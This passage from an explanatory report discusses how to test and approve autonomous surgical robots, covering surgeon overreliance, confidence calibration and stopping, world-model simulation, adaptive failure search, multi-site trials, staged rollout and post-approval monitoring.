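They also warn that surgeons may lose track of the situation while the robot works. A surgeon who has been watching may need longer to understand the same picture than one who has been steering the instrument and knows where it is and what will happen next. Clinical experience offers limited guidance so far, because most surgical robots with FDA authorisation provide only basic assistance and just three carry out a surgeon's plan without direct control, according to a review cited by Khanna and colleagues.

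A reliable robot could still be dangerous if surgeons rely on it too much. If the needle robot fails in one pickup in 1,000 and an operation includes 20 pickups, the surgeon sees a failure about once in 50 operations. After months without a problem, the surgeon may watch less closely and be out of practice at doing the task by hand. Nagy and Haidegger consider this loss of skill especially risky when failures are infrequent. Their argument is plausible, and they point to a similar trend towards reliance in self-driving cars, but they present no trial of surgeons taking over from a robot.

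Overreliance could have a large effect on the pass mark. The earlier calculation assumed that a surgeon would stop nine out of ten harmful failures, which raised the acceptable failure rate from 0.1% to 1%. If overreliance reduced this to five out of ten, the acceptable rate would be 0.2%. The manufacturer would then need 1,497 trials without a failure instead of 299, even though the robot had not changed.

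Testers can measure handover by inserting faults while surgeons supervise the robot on a phantom or in a simulator. Such a study should include long uneventful periods, because a surgeon who expects a fault every few minutes will be unusually alert. Even then, an afternoon in a laboratory can't reproduce the habits surgeons form over a year. Khanna and colleagues want surgeons to be trained to recognise errors and take over, and hospitals to have protocols for switching to manual or open surgery. Before the device goes into use, testers could check whether a team can follow these protocols, but not how well the team will remember them two years later.

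Surgeons also differ in technique. They may hold the endoscope close to the tissue or farther back for a wider view, put the needle down in different places, or carry out the same steps in a different order. Khanna and colleagues describe a European project to build a robotic assistant that passes needles to the surgeon's instruments and takes them back. Its software uses video and movement data to predict the next action. Such predictions could be wrong when a surgeon works in an unusual order, even if the surgeon makes no mistake. Testers can add several surgeons and styles to a suite, but these will still be only a sample of those the device could encounter.

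The robot has to determine whether a command is meant for it, as well as deal with ambiguous or mistaken commands. In a busy operating room, "pick up the needle" might be an instruction to a nurse or part of an explanation to a trainee. Earlier tests of wording assumed that the surgeon was addressing the robot. Recorded conversations would cover some of these situations, but testers would also need exercises with a full team to see how people adapt when a robot answers the wrong person.

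### Confidence and stopping

A device could reduce the danger of unlisted conditions by stopping whenever it is likely to fail. For this to work, its confidence has to match its accuracy. A device is *calibrated* if, among all the cases in which it reports a confidence of $c$, it is right in a share $c$ of them:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=c)=c$$

If the needle robot reports 90% confidence before each of 100 pickups, about 90 should succeed. A robot that succeeded in only 70 would be overconfident.

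AI models can be confidently wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that an image-recognition network misidentified, one as a typewriter keyboard with 83% certainty and the other as a stone wall with 88%. High reported confidence therefore can't serve as a safeguard until somebody has checked it. These were ordinary photographs, so the examples don't show how often a surgical policy would make such mistakes.

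A simple rule for stopping compares the cost of a mistake with the cost of a pause. If a bad grasp costs $H$ and an unnecessary pause costs $D$, the robot should act only when

$$(1-c)H<D,\qquad\text{or}\qquad c>1-\frac{D}{H}$$

If a bad grasp does 20 times as much harm as a pause, the robot should act only when its confidence is above 95%. Suppose it reports 97% confidence but succeeds in only 85% of such cases. The 95% threshold is still right, but the robot will act because its confidence is too high, even though the expected harm from a bad grasp is $0.15\times20=3$ times the harm from pausing.

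Good calibration on average can hide poor calibration for some patients. Suppose the robot always reports 90% confidence. It succeeds in 92% of pickups in patients with ordinary anatomy and 52% in patients with unusual anatomy, who make up 5% of the total. The average is 90%, so the robot looks perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is far too high for the patients who most need it to stop. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make a similar distinction between guarantees that hold on average and guarantees that hold for each kind of case, and point out that a patient wants to know how reliable a result is in her own case.

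Success scores that count a safe stop as a failure, as LIBERO-MOR's do, can also rank the wrong device higher. The table gives an invented example.

| Result of trials in heavy smoke | Robot E | Robot F |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up the needle | 80% | 85% |
| Stops and asks for help | 18% | 3% |
| Makes a harmful grasp | 2% | 12% |

Robot F has the higher success rate, but most surgeons would probably prefer robot E. A suite can correct this by recording stops separately and reporting the device's confidence before each attempt. It should also count unnecessary stops in clear conditions, just as a test of ambiguous commands should count unnecessary questions.

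The SurgVIL experiments did not measure the policies' confidence or their ability to stop. People watched the robot and ended any trial that looked dangerous, so the experiments don't show whether the policies could have detected the danger themselves. A surgeon would need to know that before looking away from the robot.

Even if a suite scored confidence properly, calibration at the listed levels of smoke wouldn't guarantee calibration when the robot first encounters surgical mesh. The policy may treat the mesh as ordinary tissue and report high confidence because nothing in its training suggests otherwise. This is why Gansch and Adee doubt that a system's own uncertainty estimates can deal with things missing from its design.

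### Which gaps can testers close?

Balendran and colleagues compare medical AI with thalidomide, a drug whose harm to unborn children became clear only after patients had used it. The disaster led to systematic monitoring of medicines after approval. Like a clinical trial, a robustness suite can miss a harm because it is rare, because the people at risk are not represented, or because nobody thought to measure it.

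The table separates what testers could add to a suite from what needs another kind of evidence. A gap marked "not testable before use" may still be partly predictable, but testers can't measure it adequately beforehand.

| Gap | How far testers can close it | Reason or example |
|---|---|---|
| Known variants of anatomy | By extending the list | Build a swapped duct and artery into a phantom |
| Disease and scars from earlier surgery | By another method | Use tissue and recordings from many different patients |
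| Bleeding and deformation caused by the robot | By another method | Let the robot act on tissue that responds, including in animals |
| Likely pairs of perturbations | By extending the list | Test smoke with bleeding, or delay with moving tissue |
| Unexpected combinations | By another method | Search for harmful combinations, since there are too many to list |
| Known forms of drift | By extending the list | Start trials with increasing calibration errors |
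| Rare intermittent faults | By another method | Run the robot continuously for long periods |
| Changes between stages of an operation | By another method | Test whole procedures |
| Handover and team communication | By another method | Insert faults while surgical teams supervise the robot |
| Overreliance and loss of skill over months | Not testable before use | Habits form during ordinary work |
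| Confidence and stopping in listed conditions | By extending the list | Record confidence, correct stops and unnecessary stops |
| Confidence in unforeseen conditions | Not testable before use | Nobody can choose the test cases in advance |
| Events missing from everyone's model | Not testable before use | They become visible only when something surprising happens |

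## What can show how a device behaves under conditions nobody listed?

Several methods can expose conditions that a test suite missed, though none is enough on its own. Testers can run the device in a learned simulator, search deliberately for failures, or take the device to unfamiliar hospitals. Hospitals can then introduce it in stages, and manufacturers can monitor it after approval. These methods matter because scores on artificial perturbations do not consistently predict performance in use. In one chest X-ray study, results on standard perturbations barely tracked how accuracy changed on a different scanner.

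### Do suite scores predict performance in use?

The best evidence on how devices handle new data comes from radiology. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies of 86 algorithms, each tested on its developers' own data and on data from elsewhere. Performance was lower on the outside data for 70 of the 86 (81%). It fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 algorithms, and by at least 0.10 for 21 of those. No characteristic of the studies explained which algorithms lost most. A second review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found that performance fell by an average of 6% across 77 studies, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

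The 81% figure counts any decrease, however small, and chance alone would produce a decrease about half the time. The studies also covered very different diseases and types of scan, the outside datasets were usually smaller, and Yu and colleagues could not rule out publication bias. Still, a quarter of the algorithms performed substantially worse on outside data. The reviews show that ordinary test scores tend to be optimistic, but they don't show whether a robustness suite would have predicted the losses.

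To answer that, researchers have to compare artificial perturbations with natural changes. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, did so for models that label the parts of a street scene. They compared each model's score on digitally altered photographs with its score on photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. Averaged over 15 corruptions, the correlation was 0.759, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Individual corruptions varied widely:

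| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to the real conditions in which it predicts performance. The poor result for night also fits the SegSTRONG-C finding that darkening an image is a weak substitute for dimming the lamp.

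The medical evidence is less favourable to simple perturbations. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, trained models to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from one make of scanner and tested them on X-rays from another. They matched the two groups of patients by age and by the share with pneumonia. They then used five standard perturbations, such as blur and higher contrast, each at one severity, to try to predict the change in accuracy. Predictions from the best of these, a change in sharpness, had a correlation of only 0.30 with the real change.

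The alternative was a generative model that redraws each X-ray as if the other scanner had taken it, while largely preserving the patient's anatomy. The change predicted from the redrawn images had a correlation of 0.93 with the real change. Accuracy fell on one scanner and rose on the other, and only the redrawn images predicted the rise.

The 0.93 pools the two scanner changes, which makes it less impressive than it looks. A method might tell the harmful change from the harmless one but rank the nine models within each no better than chance. If the two groups did not overlap, it would still score about 0.53 on Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings. The redrawn images scored 0.49. They seem to predict which scanner will cause trouble, but this experiment gives little reason to think they predict which model will handle the change best. Agreement was higher, at 0.83, when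 the scanner and the patients' recorded sex changed together, though that figure also pools several groups.

The method also needs images from the second scanner to train the generator, so it can't represent a scanner that nobody has used yet. On mammograms its correlation was 0.69, and it underestimated the loss on one older scanner.

Two further results show how a synthetic test can mislead. *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs* (2026) compared models on artificial and real lung scans. For detecting nodules and for judging their size, the best model on artificial scans was also the best on real ones, but this was never so for naming the part of the lung containing the nodule. In *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026), software for detecting strokes did no better than guessing on unaltered scans from an outside collection,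 yet one version did clearly better after the researchers added simulated noise. That version's retention ratio would have been above 100%, but the researchers warn that this reflects sensitivity to the type of input, not a benefit from noise.

None of these studies links a surgical device's suite score to patient outcomes. The nearest cautionary example is software designed to help doctors find polyps during a colonoscopy. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that such software improved detection scores in validation, but in a randomised trial in community practice it did not help doctors find more adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer. It also led to more irrelevant findings and longer procedures. That software had been judged on accuracy rather than robustness, but a robustness score is at least as indirect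 a measure of patient outcomes.

### Running the policy inside a learned video

Redrawn photographs can't test a surgical robot, because it works in a closed loop. Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, used a *world model*, a video generator that has learned how a scene changes when a robot moves. Engineers don't have to program the stretch of tissue or the friction of a gripper, since the model picks these up from recordings. A trial works like this:

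1. The policy receives one real endoscope image as its starting point and chooses a series of movements.
2. The world model generates the next 12 video frames, a little over a second, showing what those movements would do.
3. The policy receives the last of these frames and chooses again.
4. When the trial ends, a person or a second AI model watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

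The researchers tested three policies, each at two stages of training, on four suturing tasks with a practice pad. They ran ten trials per task on a real da Vinci research robot, then repeated them in the world model from the same starting images. Across the 24 combinations of policy, training stage and task, the correlation between real and simulated success rates was 0.718 when people judged the videos and 0.756 when the AI model did. Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a real success rate, so the correlation would have been well below 1 even with a perfect simulator. The correlation also varied by task, and was 0.468 with human judges for passing the needle from one gripper to the other.

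The simulator overestimated real success rates by an average of 14 percentage points with human judges and 15 points with the AI judge. A robot that succeeds in 80% of real trials might therefore appear to succeed in about 94%. An earlier version, trained only on successful recordings, overestimated success rates by 32.5 points, which suggests that a world model must be trained on failures before it can generate them.

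Zbinden and colleagues found that the simulator's errors included needles that "snapped" into a badly aligned gripper. This is a serious weakness for robustness testing, because perturbations such as calibration errors are meant to misalign the gripper. The simulator may overstate the robot's performance most when the robot is in difficulty.

The evidence on animal tissue is much more limited. The team tested one policy on three steps of gallbladder removal, running each step three times on tissue taken from pigs. The real robot succeeded in seven of nine trials and the simulated one in eight of nine. Seven successes in nine are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 40% to 97%. With only one policy, the experiment also couldn't show whether the simulator ranks policies correctly on tissue.

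Zbinden and colleagues also gave the simulator unusual movements absent from its training recordings, but did not compare the resulting videos with a real robot. They attribute the simulator's false outcomes partly to gaps in its training data. A world model is therefore least trustworthy in conditions nobody has recorded, although it can combine familiar elements in new ways. The team considers tests on a real robot essential for final validation.

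World models for general-purpose robots have done better. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with a ranking of eight policies from real trials, which rose as the researchers added more varied scenes and tasks. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations on four tasks, though its scores were again slightly too high. Its starting positions came from the range used to train the simulator, so the result doesn't extend to unfamiliar ones.

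Medical world models remain immature. In *Medical world models in healthcare*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 300 sources and found that only 14 studies met their strict definition, and that most research in the field was retrospective, limited to one task or preclinical. They warn that better generators also make it easier to produce outcomes that look plausible but are medically wrong.

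Gamazo Tejero, Zbinden and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams*, built a successor fast enough for a person to control live, including from the console of a commercial surgical robot. Testers could use such a simulator to study handover from device to surgeon, which no suite covers. The released model covers only suturing on a practice pad, so for now a surgeon could rehearse taking over after a dropped needle but not after a vessel starts to bleed.

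### Searching for failures

A suite applies the same conditions whatever the results. In *adaptive search*, each result determines the next condition, so testing concentrates where the device is weakest.

Suppose the needle robot copes with smoke and with delayed movements, but fails when smoke hides 12–14% of the view and the delay is 120–140 milliseconds. If the tests cover smoke from 0 to 20% and delays from 0 to 200 milliseconds, this failure region is 1% of the total. Testers who choose conditions at random need 299 trials for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. An adaptive search would begin with a few widely spaced conditions and record how far the gripper ended up from the needle, not just whether the robot succeeded. If that distance grew as conditions approached the failure region, the search could follow the trend and might find the failure in a few dozen trials. If the robot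 worked perfectly up to the edge of the region, there would be no trend and the search would do little better than random testing.

The raw results can't be read as a failure rate, because the search deliberately spends its time in bad conditions. Testers can correct for this by weighting each trial. Let $p(x)$ be how often condition $x$ occurs in real operations and $q(x)$ how often the search chose it. The estimated failure rate over $n$ trials is

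$$\hat F=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{fail}_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $\text{fail}_i$ is 1 if trial $i$ failed and 0 otherwise. If the search spends 50 of 100 trials in a region that accounts for 1% of real pickups, each of those trials gets a weight of $0.01/0.5=0.02$. With 20 failures there and none elsewhere, the estimate is 0.4%, not 20%. The correction works only if testers know how often each condition occurs in surgery and the search leaves no condition with a zero chance of selection.

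The gradient search that Guo and colleagues used on π0 is related, but they used it for training and it changed only the robot's movements. Engineers would probably run a wider search in simulation, since it needs many trials and some would damage equipment. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 247 papers on robot testing, describes the familiar problem that simulators don't fully reproduce friction, deforming materials or sensor noise. A search makes this worse because it tends to find errors in the simulator as well as errors in the robot. Testers should therefore use the real machine to repeat every failure the search finds.

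A search also explores only the variables it is given. It can find a dangerous combination of smoke and delay that nobody suspected, but it cannot find a problem involving surgical mesh if the simulator does not include mesh.

### New hospitals, equipment and patients

Testing the device in an unfamiliar hospital, by contrast, exposes it to different scanners, habits and patients without anyone having to list the differences.

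*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trained several types of model on one collection of X-rays and tested them on others. The best model on one collection had a sensitivity of 0.1% on another, so it missed almost every positive case. More often, the models raised too many false alarms. No type of model was consistently robust, and the drop in performance depended more on the pair of collections than on the model. A single robustness score for a device may therefore be less informative than a result for each kind of hospital where it will be used.

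Authorised products can show similar gaps. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* (Kumar, Dougherty and colleagues, 2025) describes FDA-cleared software that looks for neck fractures on CT scans. Its sensitivity was about 90% in one large study and about 55% in a later evaluation in routine practice. The paper doesn't establish why the results differed. Possible reasons include differences in the patients or in how subtle their fractures were.

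The number of sites limits what such tests can show, even if each site supplies thousands of cases. Suppose one hospital in ten uses a type of endoscope light that causes the needle robot to make errors. A trial at five randomly chosen hospitals has a $0.9^5\approx59\%$ chance of including no hospital with that light. Testers would need 29 hospitals for a 95% chance of including at least one. Manufacturers also tend to recruit large teaching hospitals, which makes rural clinics and older equipment easier to miss.

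Testing a surgical robot at a new site means moving real equipment. Zbinden and colleagues complain that cable-driven robots vary from one unit to another, and that researchers struggle to reproduce the exact positions of the arms and endoscope. These differences make policies harder to compare, but they are useful here because a policy that works only on the robot in its developers' laboratory should fail a test at other sites. Testers could begin by sending the same practice pad and needles to 29 hospitals, before anyone operates on a patient.

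### Introducing the device in stages

A hospital can limit the harm from an undiscovered problem by giving the device more freedom only as evidence accumulates.

| Stage | What the needle robot does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Receives live video and speech but does not move | Unfamiliar scenes, misplaced targets, responses to speech meant for someone else |
| Supervised | Picks up needles while a surgeon stands ready to stop it | Failed grasps, contact with tissue, the time surgeons take to intervene |
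| Wider use | Works in more hospitals and with less experienced teams | Rare patients, local differences, gradual loss of attention |

The silent stage resembles the shadow deployment in the FDA's discussion paper. It has limits, but it is useful for a robot. After 200 operations, the team could count how often the robot would have reacted to a conversation with a nurse, or reached for a clip instead of the needle. They would also have a list of scenes from real surgery that no test suite contains.

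Live use has exposed problems that stored data did not. Reinke and colleagues describe a Google Health system for grading retinal photographs that was highly accurate on past images but less usable in clinics because of the pace of work and the conditions in which staff took photographs. A silent or supervised stage could reveal such problems while few patients depended on the result.

The early stages are too small to rule out rare harm. If a hospital completes 50 supervised operations without an injury, the true injury rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. The hospital should decide in advance how many operations each stage needs and which events will stop the programme. Otherwise, it could move to the next stage just because a month passed without incident.

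Early patients are also unlikely to be typical. Surgeons will probably choose straightforward cases for the first supervised operations. This is the right decision for those patients, but it leaves cases with inflammation or scar tissue until later, when supervision is less close. A better plan would add difficult cases gradually while supervision is still strictest.

### Monitoring after approval

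Some failures will appear only after thousands of operations. Regulators learn about many of them from incident reports. US rules require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, and hospitals have reporting duties too.

These reports are valuable because anyone can describe an event that no test anticipated, but they are a poor measure of how often it happens. The FDA warns users of its public database that they cannot calculate rates from it, because events are under-reported, details are unverified and information about how often people use a device is missing. Suppose the database contains 12 reports of the needle robot scratching an organ. The actual number of events would be 24 if staff report half of them and 240 if they report one in twenty. A rise in reports may mean that the robot has become worse, or only that a news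 story has prompted more people to report.

Near misses are even more likely to go unreported. When a surgeon stops the robot in time, nobody is injured, and a busy team has little reason to fill in a form. Yet these events would show whether the robot's safety depends on surgeons stepping in. The robot's logs could fill much of this gap by automatically recording every pickup, failed grasp and takeover, which would also supply the missing total.

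With that total, a manufacturer can watch for a change in the failure rate. Suppose the robot normally fails in 1 pickup in 1,000, and something doubles that rate. The manufacturer would then expect 20 failures in 10,000 pickups instead of 10. An alarm set at 16 failures would catch the doubling about 84% of the time and would go off by chance about 5% of the time. At 20 pickups per operation, 10,000 pickups take 500 operations. One hospital performing four a week would need almost two and a half years, whereas 50 such hospitals sharing their data would need two and a half weeks.

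*Drift detection* can give an earlier warning by monitoring the device's inputs instead of its failures. For example, software could compare this month's endoscope images with those from the approval tests and raise an alarm if the new ones are darker or smokier. This can happen before anyone is hurt, and no expert has to label the images. But a change in the inputs is not always harmful. One of the two scanner changes that Stammel and colleagues studied raised accuracy, and a drift detector would probably have flagged both. A detector can also miss a dangerous change in something it doesn't measure, such as a new suture needle that looks the same but is more slippery.

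An alarm helps only if someone has the authority to act on it. The manufacturer's plan should state who investigates, how quickly, and at what point hospitals stop using the robot.

### How much evidence before approval?

If a device works, each further year of testing keeps it from patients who could benefit, and incident reports do not record the harm they suffer without it. Supporters of earlier approval can also argue that some problems, such as overreliance, will not appear until the device is in use, however long the testing lasts.

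The best argument against monitoring is that it finds failures only after they happen to patients. Those patients may not know they are part of the test, and under-reporting can allow the harm to continue for years. The device's supposed benefit may also be absent, as it was in the community trial of the polyp software.

A rough calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Let $n$ be the number of operations that would take place during the extra testing, and $b$ the number of injuries the device prevents per operation. Let $q$ be the chance that it has a hidden fault which the extra testing would have found, $h$ the injuries this fault causes per operation, and $m$ the number of operations before monitoring detects it. Earlier approval prevents more injuries than it causes if

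$$b\,n>q\,h\,m$$

Suppose a year's delay affects 10,000 operations and the device prevents 2 injuries per 1,000, so waiting results in 20 injuries that the device would have prevented. Suppose also that the device has a 20% chance of having a hidden fault that causes 10 injuries per 1,000 operations. If monitoring finds the fault after 5,000 operations, the expected harm from it is 10 injuries, and earlier approval is better. If under-reporting delays its discovery until 20,000 operations, the expected harm is 40 injuries, and waiting is better.

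Whether early approval is justified can therefore depend on how quickly a fault is detected, which is an argument for making approval conditional on automatic logs and a staged introduction. In this example, a first stage of 500 closely supervised operations would limit the expected harm to one injury if the team recognised the fault by the end of that stage. The benefit would also be small at first, because few patients would have access to the device.

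A manufacturer should have to test for hazards that testers can reproduce safely on a phantom or animal tissue, because patients gain nothing if those hazards are first discovered during their care. It should not have to prove that surgical mesh is the last unexpected problem, because faults that more testing could not have found are not a reason to delay a device.

The answer also depends on what happens to patients without the device. Surgeons already pick up needles well, so a robot that does it for them offers a small benefit, and patients lose little if it is tested for a long time first. A hospital with no stroke specialist could be justified in using a robot that removes clots from the brain earlier, because the alternative may be a long transfer or no treatment.
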